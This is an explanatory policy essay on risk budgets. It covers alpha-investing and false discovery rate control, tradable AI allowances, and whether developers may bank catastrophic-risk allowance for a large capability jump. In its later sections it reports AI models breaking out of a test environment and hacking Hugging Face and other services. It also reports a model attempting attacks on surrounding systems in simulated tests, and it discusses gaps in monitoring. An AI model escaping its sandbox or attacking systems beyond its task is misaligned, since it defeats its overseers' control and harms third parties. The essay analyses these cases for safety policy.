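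Adding to the allowance after each discovery is safe because the target limits false discoveries as a share of all discoveries. Suppose there is nothing to find in test 1. The tester has a 2.44% chance of a false discovery, which would add 5 points to the allowance, and a 97.56% chance of losing 2.5 points, so the allowance falls by 2.32 points on average. The expected number of false discoveries rises by 0.0244, while 5% of the expected number of all discoveries rises by 0.0012. The difference is 0.0232, or 2.32 points, which exactly matches the average fall in the allowance. If there is a real effect to find, the allowance rises on average by no more than 5% of the expected discoveries. Since the allowance can never drop below zero, the expected number of false discoveries can exceed 5% of the expected number of all discoveries by at most the starting allowance.

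This guarantee limits the ratio of the average number of false discoveries to the average number of all discoveries. That is weaker than limiting the false discovery rate, which is the average share of discoveries that are false. Suppose a research programme has a 90% chance of making one discovery, which is false, and a 10% chance of making 200, all true. On average, 0.9 of its 20.9 discoveries are false, or about 4%, but its false discovery rate is 90%. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016) warns that the two measures can differ widely when results vary a lot. According to *SAFFRON* (2018), the original alpha-investing rule provably limits only the ratio of averages. A modified version, in which an extra discovery never makes later thresholds stricter, limits the false discovery rate if the tests are independent.

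### A burst of errors paid for by an easy run

Early discoveries can increase the number of mistakes allowed later. Ramdas, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory*, call this piggybacking.

Suppose a tester makes 100 true discoveries in a row, which raises the allowance from 5% to 505%. The tester then runs out of good ideas and tests only effects that don't exist, staking 25% each time, which gives a threshold of 20%. The allowance lasts for about 26 of these tests on average, and about one in five produces a false discovery, or about five in total. Five out of 105 is just under 5%, so the record as a whole is within the limit, although every recent discovery is false.

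After 1,000 true discoveries, the tester could have enough allowance for about 260 useless tests at the same threshold. A tester can earn allowance even by confirming things that everyone already knows.

Testers sometimes want to spend early gains on later tests. Foster and Stine showed that alpha-investing can find more real effects than the standard method that considers all the p-values at once, if the tester already holds all the results and can examine the most promising first. Spending early gains this way, known as piggybacking, is a concern when the tests arrive over time and people act on each result.

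Ramdas and colleagues simulated 2,000 tests, with real effects in most of the first 1,000 and few of the rest. They used LORD++, an improved relative of alpha-investing that they introduced in the same paper. Once real effects became rare, the share of recent discoveries that were false rose sharply.

### When the allowance runs out

The opposite failure, alpha-death, happens after a long run of tests with nothing to find. A tester who starts with a 5% error allowance and uses half of what remains on each test has about 0.005% left after ten tests without a discovery. Even a fairly strong real effect would then fail the test, so the tester cannot make the discoveries that would restore the allowance. Ramdas and colleagues think this is reasonable for someone working through a fixed set of results, but a web company could hardly accept that it may never make another useful discovery.

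The shortage can also affect people who did not cause it. Robertson and colleagues point out that a drug company sharing one long clinical trial with others may object if its treatment faces a stricter threshold than other treatments did. Product teams within a company may be just as unhappy if their thresholds depend on other teams' results.

### Letting old results fade

Ramdas and colleagues counter piggybacking by giving old discoveries less weight. At each new test, they multiply the weight of every past discovery by a decay factor, such as 0.99. With that factor, a discovery made 69 tests ago counts about half as much as a new one. The decaying-memory false discovery rate is the expected ratio of the weighted number of false discoveries to the weighted number of all discoveries, where the denominator is set to one if it would be smaller.

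The saved allowance shrinks by the same factor. With a decay factor d, the update after each test becomes

new allowance = d × old allowance − stake + any reward.

Before the first discovery, the rule tops up the starting allowance to cancel the decay, because piggybacking comes only from rewards.

Decay limits how much allowance a tester can save. A tester who makes a discovery in every test gains 5 points each time and loses 1% of what is saved, so the allowance levels off at 500%. In the earlier example, 100 discoveries would leave about 317% instead of 505%, enough for about 15 useless tests instead of 26. After 1,000 discoveries, there would be enough for about 23 instead of 260. Decay therefore makes the burst after a long easy run much shorter, but a burst is still possible.

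If the tests are independent, the rule keeps the decaying-memory rate at or below the target at all times. In the simulation with 2,000 tests, a factor of 0.99 smoothed out most of the rise in false discoveries, but it also led the tester to find fewer of the real effects in the second half. Ramdas and colleagues considered this loss small.

Decay does little to help a tester who is running out of allowance, and after the first discovery it makes the shortage worse, because savings shrink even if the tester stakes nothing. In another simulation, where only 1% of tests had real effects, the allowance ran out despite the decay, and discoveries stopped permanently. Ramdas and colleagues suggest that the tester pause until the weighted number of discoveries is close to zero, then restart with a fresh allowance. Their simulation restarted when that number fell below 0.1. With a decay factor of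 0.99, a tester with a weighted total of one would have to wait about 230 periods to reach that threshold.

They also mention a simpler option, which is to restart on a fixed date, such as the beginning of each year.

### What later researchers changed

Pausing is a poor solution when monitoring a computer system for faults, because a serious fault may occur during the pause. Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021) make this objection in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series*, and add that nobody had proved that the error limit still holds after a restart. They kept the decay but added a minimum threshold, so testing never has to stop.

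The test threshold can have a constant minimum because older tests count for less. With a factor of 0.99, the weights of all past tests never add up to more than 100, so a threshold of 0.01% on every test uses a weighted total of at most 1%, however many tests are run. Under alpha-spending, the same threshold would use up a 5% total after 500 tests.

Rebjock and colleagues tested their rules on artificial data in which the share of anomalies ranged from 0.01% to 90%. When anomalies were very rare, the older rules found almost none. The rules with a minimum threshold still found a substantial fraction, but a larger share of their alarms were false. On real data from computer servers, both kinds of rule kept the decaying-memory false discovery rate much closer to its target than the ordinary rate, which neither kept very close. Rebjock and colleagues did not study how to choose the decay factor,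 which probably affects the results noticeably.

Other researchers have tried to relax the requirement that tests be independent. *e-GAI* (2025) applies decaying memory to e-values, an alternative to p-values. An e-value is a measure of evidence that averages at most one when there is no effect to find. Not all recent work uses decay. *Always-On Experimentation* (2026), on experiments that keep adding new treatments, limits the ordinary false discovery rate, which counts old and recent discoveries equally.

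None of these rules works well for short series. Robertson and colleagues say the rules that earn allowance are most useful for more than 1,000 tests. They applied several of them to STAMPEDE, a prostate cancer trial that had reported on seven treatments. Under LORD++, none of the seven passed, and the threshold for the eighth was 0.02%. When 5% was instead divided equally among 20 possible treatments, abiraterone passed and the threshold for the eighth was 0.25%.

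### How false discoveries differ from catastrophes

A cumulative budget for catastrophic AI risk resembles alpha-spending more than alpha-investing, because its total is fixed. A tester who has used 1% of a 5% total can use the other 4% on a single test, and the chance of any false discovery stays within 5%. Similarly, a developer with full banking can use all its saved allowance at once and stay within its total, provided its risk estimates are right.

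Alpha-investing lets testers earn extra allowance because each discovery leaves room for more false ones without raising the share that are false. A developer earns no extra allowance from a year without a catastrophe and can save only what it leaves unused, so its bank can never exceed the cumulative budget. Its bank is therefore smaller than a successful tester's, but using any of it risks a catastrophe, which is much worse than a mistaken result.

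A web company can reverse a useless change it has adopted, and researchers can repeat an experiment they doubt. Five false discoveries among 105 may be acceptable because the other hundred are worth having. Ramdas and colleagues also let a discovery in an important test count several times over. Even with that weighting, true discoveries can make up for false ones, whereas no number of safe years makes up for a catastrophe.

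When the web company runs out of error allowance, the rule is at fault, because the company loses discoveries it could have made safely. But an AI developer that has used its whole cumulative risk budget is supposed to stop, and restarting with a fresh allowance would defeat the purpose of a finite total.

Rebjock and colleagues' decay rule lets past errors fade, and its minimum threshold allows a small, steady flow of false discoveries forever. This is acceptable when only the share of recent discoveries that are false matters. A regulator could likewise shrink a developer's bank of unused risk allowance every year, but it would have to keep counting past risk in full.

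Finally, a tester knows much more about the chance of error than an AI developer knows about the chance of catastrophe. When there is nothing to find, a valid test with a 1% threshold gives a false discovery at most 1% of the time, and a web company can check this by comparing a page with itself thousands of times. Robertson and colleagues note that if the true chance of error is up to 10% higher than the threshold implies, the limit on the false discovery rate rises by only the same proportion, from 5% to 5.5%. An AI developer's estimate of catastrophic risk could be wrong by a factor of ten, and nobody can repeat a year thousands of times to check it.

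## Proposals for tradable AI allowances, and whether survival renews a risk budget

Most proposals for tradable AI allowances limit something easier to measure than catastrophic risk, such as electricity or computing power. Few include a rule for the allowances a company doesn't use.

### Allowances for electricity and computing power

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose a yearly limit on the power that companies use to run AI models for customers. They want to cut emissions and help smaller companies compete, not to prevent catastrophes. A governing body would give each company free allowances every year, and the company could sell or bank any spare ones. The limit would not cover training new models, because Bornstein and Bedi think a cap there would be unrealistic and would damage research.

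The governing body would calculate each company's allowances as

allowances = computation × benchmark × assistance factor.

The benchmark is the power that an efficient company needs for each operation, and the assistance factor lets the governing body favour or penalise particular companies.

Under this formula, a company's later allocations fall if it saves allowances by computing less, but not necessarily if it saves them by using less power. Suppose a company performs 100 units of computation a year at the benchmark efficiency, and its allowances depend on its average computation over the previous two years. If it performs only 80 units one year, it banks 20 allowances, but it then receives 90 instead of 100 in each of the next two years and so loses everything it saved. If it performs the full 100 units with 20% less power, it also banks 20 allowances, and its later allocations don't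 fall unless the benchmark does.

Bornstein and Bedi leave banking out of their mathematical analysis, which covers a single year. A company in their model chooses its computation x to balance better performance against cost, and the best choice is

x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1)),

where a is the cost of each operation, b is the market price of the allowance for it, and k describes how quickly extra computation improves performance. Without allowances, b drops out of the formula. If k is 1 and the allowance costs as much as the operation itself, the company computes 29% less. It sells every allowance it doesn't use, since the model has no next year to save for. The price is also fixed in advance, whereas in a real market it would depend partly on how many allowances companies had banked.

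Christoph proposes a permit system for AI training in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, an article for the World Economic Forum. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap the total computing power for them in each period. Developers would need permits for these runs, and independent evaluations would set a multiplier for each developer. A run that uses 100 units of computing power would need 50 permits with a multiplier of 0.5 and 200 permits with a multiplier of 2.

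Christoph does not discuss whether developers could save permits for a later period. If they could, the multiplier would determine how much computing power the saved permits covered. A hundred saved permits would cover 200 units for the safer developer and 50 for the other, so if a developer's safeguards got worse, its saved permits would cover less. But Christoph warns that computing power is not the same as harm. One run that used three years' permits would probably produce a more capable model than three separate runs, and the multiplier would have to rise to account for this.

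Christoph blames the early price crash in the EU carbon market on governments issuing too many allowances. The ban on saving allowances for 2008 also contributed, so a regulator that copied the carbon market for AI would soon have to decide whether to allow saving.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, a recommendation rather than a prediction, includes a cap on computing hardware. According to Semafor, the group is headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and wants the United States and China to pause frontier research together for a time. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), countries would cap their production of robots and computing hardware and auction permits, which companies could then trade. The public would receive the revenue as a dividend. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*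 reports that tradable permits might also cover consumer chips if their production seemed likely to double.

Saving would matter much less under this cap than under falling risk ceilings, because the plan would let production grow up to fourfold a year. If companies saved a whole year's permits, they would raise the next year's total by only a quarter. A developer that saved a whole year's allowance while its ceilings halved each year could impose three times as much risk the next year as that year's ceiling alone would allow.

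### Allowances for risk itself

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* comes closest to proposing an annual ceiling on the probability of catastrophe. Under one of its options, the government would limit the existential risk that each company may impose, for example to less than 1% a month, and independent assessors would estimate that risk. This option is the group's best guess at the ideal rule, but the group expects it to need more preparation than the alternatives and to be hard to run competently.

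Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) presents an economic model of this kind of ceiling. The ceiling limits the hazard, the instantaneous chance of catastrophe per month, given that none has happened yet. A constant hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. The ceiling applies at every moment, so developers get no credit for time spent below it.

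Gan illustrates the effect of credit with an 18-month scenario based on the AI Futures Project's assumptions. It runs from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost every mental task. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe over the 18 months is 75%. The hazard rises from 0.0047 to 1.20 a month, and passes the combined ceiling for three companies, 0.0492, after 13.1 months.

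Gan's formulas imply that by then the companies would have used about 0.20 of the 0.64 that the ceiling had allowed them. If they could bank the other 0.44, they could continue at full speed until about month 17.3, when the hazard would be ten times the ceiling. Banking would shorten the time that the ceiling slows them down from the last five months of the original schedule to the last three weeks.

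*Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation*, an undated web guide, suggests a cap on "delegation risk", the harm that organisations risk by handing tasks to AI systems. Organisations could trade parts of the cap, and a company could let its own teams trade too. The guide suggests that the company lower its total by 10% a year. Over all future years, the caps would add up to ten times the first year's, so the cumulative budget would be finite. The guide has no rule for unused amounts.

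*Risk Contracts*, an older proposal posted on LessWrong that appears to date from 2016, describes a tradable budget for the probability of destroying humanity. In its example, the holder starts with 5 × 10⁻¹², or five chances in a trillion. The holder subtracts the estimated risk of each action and must never let the budget fall below zero. Anyone who builds an intelligent agent must give it part of their own budget. Holders can save unused budget indefinitely but can never borrow.

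In the discussion below the post, its writer suggests giving each person alive in 2016 a risk budget of 10⁻¹⁵. With roughly 7.4 billion people, the budgets would total about 7 in a million, less than a thousandth of a 1% annual ceiling.

Selling would be almost impossible, because the seller has to deduct the probability that the buyer will break the contract, and a breach counts as heavily as destroying the world. Someone with a budget of five in a trillion could sell only to a buyer who was nearly certain to keep the contract. The proposal was written mainly with AI systems in mind, because whoever builds one can influence how reliably it will keep to the contract.

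Suppose each AI system builds the next one and passes on half its risk budget, and each extra unit of safety work halves the risk that the new system goes wrong. The tenth system then needs ten units of work, and the first ten need 55 altogether. The first hundred need 5,050. The budgets halve with each new system, just as the annual ceilings halve with each new year.

### The objection that survival renews the budget

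A reader of *Risk Contracts* replied that a person who survives a risk gets the whole risk budget back. Someone who drives to the cinema accepts perhaps a 1 in 10 million chance of dying. Before the trip, that is a reason to stay at home. After returning safely, the driver has as much life ahead as someone who never went out, so there is no reason to deduct the risk from the driver's budget.

The reader then considered Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers, spun before each pull, so that each pull has a one-in-six chance of killing the player. If the player starts with a budget of 1 and deducts a sixth for each pull, six pulls use it up and seven would use 7/6. But the chance of dying within seven pulls is 1 − (5/6)^7, or 72%, so the player has a 28% chance of surviving even though the deductions add up to more than 100%.

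Part of this complaint is about arithmetic. Seven pulls add up to a risk of 7/6 if the player counts them one at a time, but 72% if the player treats them as one event, so the total depends on the grouping. The writer replied that the difference is negligible for small probabilities, and it is also negligible for the yearly risks in the halving example. Measuring risk as a hazard removes the problem. A pull with a one-in-six chance of death has a hazard of −ln(5/6), or 0.182, so seven pulls total 1.276 however the player groups them, which corresponds to a 1 − e^(−1.276), or 72%, chance of death.

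Better arithmetic answers only part of the objection. Suppose each pull wins a prize, and the player has set a lifetime limit of 50% on the chance of dying. The chance of death is 42% over three pulls and 52% over four, so the limit forbids the fourth. But if the first three were worth the risk, and a player who survives them has as much to live for and is offered the same prize at the same odds, it is hard to see why the player should stop.

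Planning ahead gives the same result. Before the game starts, the value of planning four pulls instead of three is

(5/6)³ × (the value of a fourth pull to someone who has survived three).

The factor (5/6)³, about 0.58, is the chance of reaching the fourth pull. It makes the difference smaller but can't turn a good bet into a bad one. A player who weighs each outcome by its probability therefore doesn't need a budget, and stops when the prizes have become less valuable or life has become more valuable.

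Pollution and radiation differ from catastrophic risk because their effects last. Sulphur dioxide that a plant did not emit in 1995 never reached a lake, and a radiation dose received at age 30 can still cause cancer at 60, so past emissions and doses affect how much more is safe. A year's risk of catastrophe that does not come true usually has no lasting effect. Published model weights are an exception because they remain dangerous for years, but a regulator can count that danger without keeping a record of risks that have already passed.

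### Replies to the objection

*Risk Contracts* answered that the budget measures what fraction of all possible futures an action destroys, including those in which the person who acted did not survive. On that measure, the first pull destroys a sixth of the futures whatever happens next. This restates the disagreement without settling it, because a player deciding about the fourth pull cannot affect futures that the first three have already destroyed.

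A better reply is that several people may each take risks with the same world. The writer asked what would happen if everyone thought a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the world was worth taking for a huge personal gain. If a thousand people acted on that judgement, the chance of catastrophe would be 63%. Each would have judged the probability correctly but counted the whole gain and only their own part of the loss. A shared limit, agreed in advance, would prevent this.

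But that reply supports a limit on many people acting at once, and a limit that resets every month would work just as well. The AI Futures Project's ceiling resets monthly, and a company that imposed a 1% hazard every month for five years would have a 45% chance of causing a catastrophe. To show that past risk should count, the argument has to cover people who make decisions one after another.

An AI company's board will be made up of different people in ten years, and governments change too. Each board or government could accept a 1% risk for the benefits of its own years in charge, although most of the loss would fall on people who come later. If every new board received a full budget, the budget would not restrain anyone for long. A finite total prevents this only if each board inherits what remains of the previous board's budget.

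The objection still has some force, because later decision-makers may understand AI better than those who fixed the total and may face choices that nobody foresaw. A strict cumulative budget could forbid a small risk from an AI system that would stop a deadly pandemic, even if nearly everyone then alive wanted to take that risk. Whether past risk should count therefore depends largely on whether people trust future boards and governments to decide well.

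The readers also disagreed about how much allowance a careful year should save. *Risk Contracts* proposed charging the budget with an upper bound on each risk instead of a best guess. A developer that knew little about its own systems would then have a high upper bound and could save almost nothing, which would be a useful safeguard. One reader objected that upper bounds leave out the failures nobody has thought of. He gave the example of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998 despite its sophisticated risk models. He argued that people who have to stay within a model's limits tend to take less of the risk it measures and more of the risk it leaves out. An AI developer could likewise bank allowance by shifting danger to places its estimates did not cover.

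### What each view means for saved allowance

In the example of halving ceilings, a developer's budget for all time is 2%. Three developers that have each survived three years could have used very different amounts of it.

| Developer | Risk imposed so far | Left if past risk counts | Left if survival renews the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used 40% of each ceiling | 0.7% | 1.3% | 2% |
| Used each ceiling in full | 1.75% | 0.25% | 2% |
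| Borrowed the whole budget in year one | 2% | 0% | 2% |

If survival renews the budget, the careful developer has no claim to the 1.05% it banked, but it doesn't need one because it gets the full 2% back. The other two developers also get their full 2% back, so the careful developer gains nothing from holding back for three years.

Renewal also removes the reason for lowering the ceilings. Year four has a ceiling of 0.125% only because the first three ceilings allocated 1.75 percentage points of the budget to earlier years. If the budget were full again, the developer could restart the series at 1% every year, which would amount to a flat 1% annual ceiling with no cumulative limit. A regulator that accepted the renewal argument could still lower the ceilings because safety methods had improved or society had more to lose, but not because of the risk already taken.

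The people who live through year four would have a further reason to reject the careful developer's claim. They have already benefited from three years of low risk, but that earlier caution does nothing to reduce the danger they face if the developer uses its savings to impose a 1.175% risk.

### Why a debt of risk is hard to collect

Borrowing would go wrong in a different way. A developer that borrows from later ceilings and gets through the year without a catastrophe already has its profits, and it must now hold back new systems to repay. Its board could argue that the debt is for a catastrophe that never happened. Repayment would still help, because lowering risk in the year of repayment protects everyone alive then. But the same cut by a developer with no debt would protect them just as much, so a regulator that believed survival renews the budget could not explain why the borrower in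 particular should hold back.

If the catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to collect. One reader of *Risk Contracts* offered to bet at any odds that humanity would still exist in ten years. Another jokingly asked for $1,000 immediately, to be repaid as $1,000.01 in ten years, and the first objected that this was a loan, not a bet. But anyone who bets on the end of the world has to be paid beforehand, and repays the money only if the world survives. A commenter on a 2012 Econlib post about betting likewise remarked that someone who expects the end needs a long enough debt rather than insurance.

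A developer that borrows risk is in a similar position, because its debt falls due only if the borrowed risk has done no harm. This hardly changes the incentive for small amounts, since a developer that borrows a 1% risk will still face its debt 99 times out of 100. The greater problem is that in the remaining case it cannot compensate the public, from whom it borrowed.

Courts and regulators would still be working after an event just over California's and New York's threshold for a catastrophe, and a large developer could pay damages. Few companies could pay for an event that reached OpenAI's much higher threshold, and after human extinction no one would be left to pay or collect. As the potential harm grows, a regulator therefore has to rely more on what it can collect beforehand.

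A deposit is one way to do that. Bornstein and Bedi mention a scheme in which AI companies would pay a deposit and get it back with interest if their model had caused no safety problems after a set time. For borrowed risk, the regulator would do better to return the deposit only as the developer offset the amount it had borrowed by staying below its later ceilings, because a year without an accident is weak evidence of how dangerous the year was. As with a carmaker's deposit, a developer that chose to forfeit the money would leave the borrowed risk without an offset.

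*Risk Contracts* has a stricter rule for sales that could also apply to borrowing. If the regulator treated a failure to repay as equivalent to a catastrophe and deducted its probability from the developer's budget in advance, a developer with a 5% chance of defaulting and a budget of 2% could not borrow at all. A milder version would deduct only the expected extra risk from default, so a developer that borrowed 0.5% with a 20% chance of defaulting would have a further 0.1% deducted from its budget at once.

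The regulator would then have to estimate the chance of default, which depends on future governments as well as the developer. When NHTSA approved carmakers' carry-back plans, it had no reason to consider whether Congress would abolish the fine before they repaid.

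## A developer that saves its allowance for one large capability jump

The developer in the halving example used 40% of its ceiling in each of the first three years and has banked 1.05%. In year four it wants to build a system far more capable than any it has tested. Without banking, it is allowed to impose a risk of only 0.125% that year, which could rule the project out, but full banking raises the limit to 1.175%.

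### What saving rewards

Without banking, a developer already under its ceiling gains nothing by cutting its risk further. Suppose closer monitoring of its systems would cut its first-year risk from 0.8% to 0.4%. Both figures are under the 1% ceiling, so the rule gives it no reason to pay for the monitoring, which can be expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored systems use. With banking, the same monitoring would earn the developer 0.4 percentage points of allowance for later years.

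A developer might even take more risk to use up an allowance that is about to lapse. It could skip tests or release systems sooner until it reached its ceiling every year. Its four-year total would then be 1.875%, the same as if it saved 1.05% and used everything in year four. Banking would add nothing to that total and would postpone part of it: 0.6 points by three years, 0.3 points by two and 0.15 points by one. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the delay adds about nine days to each person's expected lifespan.

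Safety research also makes progress while the developer saves, but that doesn't lower the risk the developer may impose, because the budget is measured in risk. If better methods halve the risk of building a given system, the developer can build a more capable one at the same 1.175% risk.

Banking looks much worse if the developer would have been cautious without it. The developer would then impose 0.7% risk over the first three years and at most 0.125% in the fourth, for a total of at most 0.825%. Banking would let it impose 1.875%, more than twice as much.

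Most developers probably fall somewhere between these cases. Let q be the share of the spare 1.05 points that a developer would use up if it could not save them, and s the share it eventually spends if it can. Its risk up to the year of the jump is

without banking: 0.825% + q × 1.05%

with banking: 0.825% + s × 1.05%.

Banking lowers the total only if s is smaller than q. A developer that saves as insurance could have a low s, because it may never need its banked allowance. But one that saves for a jump plans to spend everything, so s is close to 1 and banking can at best leave the total unchanged.

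Nobody knows what q would be for AI. Radiation workers typically received about a tenth of their annual limit, so employers do not always use all that a limit allows. But a nuclear plant gained little by exposing workers to more radiation, whereas an AI developer in a close race could gain a lot by taking more risk.

### One jump or four steps

If the developer's estimates are exactly right, a single jump carries a 1.175% chance of catastrophe and four equal steps carry a combined 1.170% chance, so the choice makes almost no difference to the public's risk.

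One large jump is worse than several smaller steps only if the risk estimates may be wrong and the smaller steps would help correct them. Estimates are probably less reliable for systems that differ greatly from those already tested. OpenAI's Astra, for example, got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks, which showed only that its ability was at or above the top of the scale. OpenAI also worried that Astra had seen some of the problems in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. A developer that jumped much further might have no suitable test ready. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies may need explicit plans for a training run that produces a more capable system than they expected.

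More capability does not always bring more risk. OpenAI built a simulated test that tempted models to attack the systems around them instead of solving their assigned task. The earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted such an attack in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. However, OpenAI designed the test after a similar real incident, so the results are weak evidence about failures the company has not yet seen.

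Errors also tend to repeat. If a developer's method misses a way things could go wrong in year one, it will probably still miss it in year four, and three years without a catastrophe do little to reveal the gap.

Small steps in capability can give warnings that one large jump does not. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI had been monitoring the work it considered most dangerous, but not every training run or evaluation in which models used tools. Astra was not involved in the hacking, and OpenAI extended the monitoring before going further with Astra. A developer that had skipped straight to its most capable system would have discovered the gap in monitoring while working with that system.

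The effect of warnings can be worked out with some illustrative numbers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the developer's estimates are ten times too low. The risk of a single jump is then

0.9 × 1.175% + 0.1 × 11.75% = 2.23%.

If the developer takes four equal steps, each has an estimated risk of 0.29%, or 2.9% if the estimates are wrong. Suppose that after each step there is a 50% chance that the developer discovers the error and stops. It then takes the second step about half the time, the third a quarter of the time and the fourth an eighth. Its chance of catastrophe if the estimates are wrong falls from 11.75% to about 5.4%, and its overall risk is

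0.9 × 1.17% + 0.1 × 5.4% = 1.59%.

The result depends mostly on how often a step reveals the error in time.

| Chance that each step reveals the error in time to stop | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| One jump, no steps | 2.23% |
| 0% | 2.18% |
| 25% | 1.83% |
| 50% | 1.59% |
| 90% | 1.38% |

Without warnings, four steps are nearly as dangerous as one jump. If smaller steps also made a large error less likely, say 5% instead of 10%, the figure in the 50% row would fall to about 1.4%.

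Each percentage in the left column is the chance that the developer both notices the problem and stops. If it notices 80% of the time and stops in 60% of those cases, the combined chance is 48%. A developer that notices the problem may not stop. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, once committed to pausing training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but rolled back that commitment in February 2026.

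Warnings can also be false. If each of the first three steps had a 10% chance of causing a needless stop, a developer with accurate estimates would finish all four only 73% of the time.

Continuous monitoring would not remove the problem. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose software that estimates an AI system's risk from its behaviour and restricts its data, hardware or models to keep it within a risk budget. Their guarantee requires calibrated estimates, meaning that events given a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time. Nobody can check this for catastrophes. They also assume that the underlying risks change slowly compared with the system's moment-to-moment behaviour, and a large capability jump could break that assumption.

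### Savings that exist only on paper

Estimation errors affect both how much allowance a developer saves and how dangerous it is to use the savings. Suppose three developers each impose an actual risk equal to 80% of their ceiling every year, but estimate it with different methods.

| Developer's method | Reported use of each ceiling | Bank after three years | True risk it may impose in year four |
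|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 80% | 0.35% | 0.475% |
| Estimates half the true risk | 40% | 1.05% | 2.35% |
| Overestimates risk by a quarter | 100% | 0% | 0.1% |

All three developers have been equally careful, but the one that underestimates its risk has the largest bank. Without banking, its error would let it impose a true risk of 0.25% in year four, twice its ceiling. With banking, it may impose 2.35%, more than its cumulative budget for all time. A regulator that sees an unusually large bank should therefore check how the developer estimates its risk before treating the bank as a sign of care.

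Outside assessors would help, but the AI Futures Project expects developers to press them to accept that the developers' systems are safe. It proposes averaging several assessors' estimates, with the same weights for every company. This would make it harder for a company to benefit from one lenient assessor, but it would not correct a mistake that all the assessors made.

Assessors may also be unable to show their evidence. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to a summary by Globaia, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR said the public therefore had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. Banked allowance based on such an assessment would be hard for anyone else to audit.

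A regulator can also create false savings by overestimating risk when it sets the ceiling, as Europe overestimated emissions when it set its carbon caps before the recession. If ordinary work in year one turns out to carry a 0.4% risk where the regulator expected 1%, the public keeps the benefit if the unused allowance lapses, but a developer that can bank it can take extra risk in year four.

A developer could also claim savings later by arguing that its original estimate was too high. This is fair only if the regulator also corrects estimates that were too low. Suppose new evidence shows that the developer's risk was 0.2 points lower than reported in year one and 0.2 points higher than reported in year two. Correcting both estimates leaves the bank unchanged, but if the developer reports only the first error, it gains 0.2 points. The developer usually knows its own systems best, so it can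 often choose which evidence to look for.

### Sudden gains and steady trends

A large jump is less likely if AI improves smoothly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. The best score has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. From December 2024 to June 2026, each new record beat the last by at most 3.2 points, or less than three months of progress at that rate.

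Progress was less steady in 2024. The best model scored 130.0 that summer, then OpenAI's o1-mini reached 136.6 in September and its o1 reached 142.7 in December. These were early "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI puts the earlier pace at about 8 points a year, so the gain from 130.0 to 142.7 would previously have taken about 19 months instead of six. The sizes of these jumps are uncertain. For example, Epoch AI's 90% interval for o1-mini runs from 133.0 to 138.0.

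An index of the whole industry can also rise smoothly while individual companies make large jumps. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 133.0 in April 2025, and the company's next model in Epoch AI's table, Muse Spark, scored 152.6 a year later. That single release made about 17 months of progress at the frontier's pace. Other companies had already released stronger models, so people had some experience with systems of that ability. They would not have that experience if the leading developer saved its allowance and then jumped.

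Scores on a single benchmark can rise much faster than an average across many. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player must work out. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, scored 7.8% on it, and two months later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same conditions. ARC Prize, which makes the benchmark, calls this a "noticeable step-function change" in what the best models can do in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

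Part of the excitement came from a change in how people measured the models. The score depends on the harness, the software that presents the game to the model and decides what it can remember between moves. With a harness that kept the model's hidden reasoning and condensed long conversations, Astra scored 99.9%. Even with its reasoning turned off, it scored 96.7% in that harness, compared with 35.2% in the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, mixed the two harnesses. When both models used the same harness, Astra's score was still eight times Sol's.

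The harness effect weakens the evidence that models improve in jumps, but it also means that risk estimates may be too low. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the company raised its results without training a new model. Anyone who had relied on the earlier scores would have underestimated what Sol could already do. A developer could likewise bank allowance in years when its systems were more dangerous than its tests showed.

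Neither kind of score measures danger directly. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and a narrow scope. A general index may hardly move when a model acquires one harmful skill. The next few years may also differ from the recent past. According to Globaia's summary, METR found no clear bottleneck in Anthropic's research over the next 12 months and called the risk of even faster acceleration significant. A regulator therefore cannot assume either that large jumps will happen or that steady progress will prevent them.

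### Whether a pause stores up progress

A developer that pauses to save its allowance may also build up computing power. Chips keep arriving during the pause, so the developer can afterward train much larger systems than it could before. People who worry about a sudden rush after a pause call this stored-up potential an overhang. The AI Futures Project warns that computing power left unused under an international agreement could lead to very fast progress if the agreement broke down. In its international plan, the group proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to guard against this.

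Gan works out when a pause makes things worse, using a model with two kinds of danger. State hazard comes from keeping a system of a given capability in use, so it builds up over time. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger system, and in his model it depends on how far capability rises, not on how fast.

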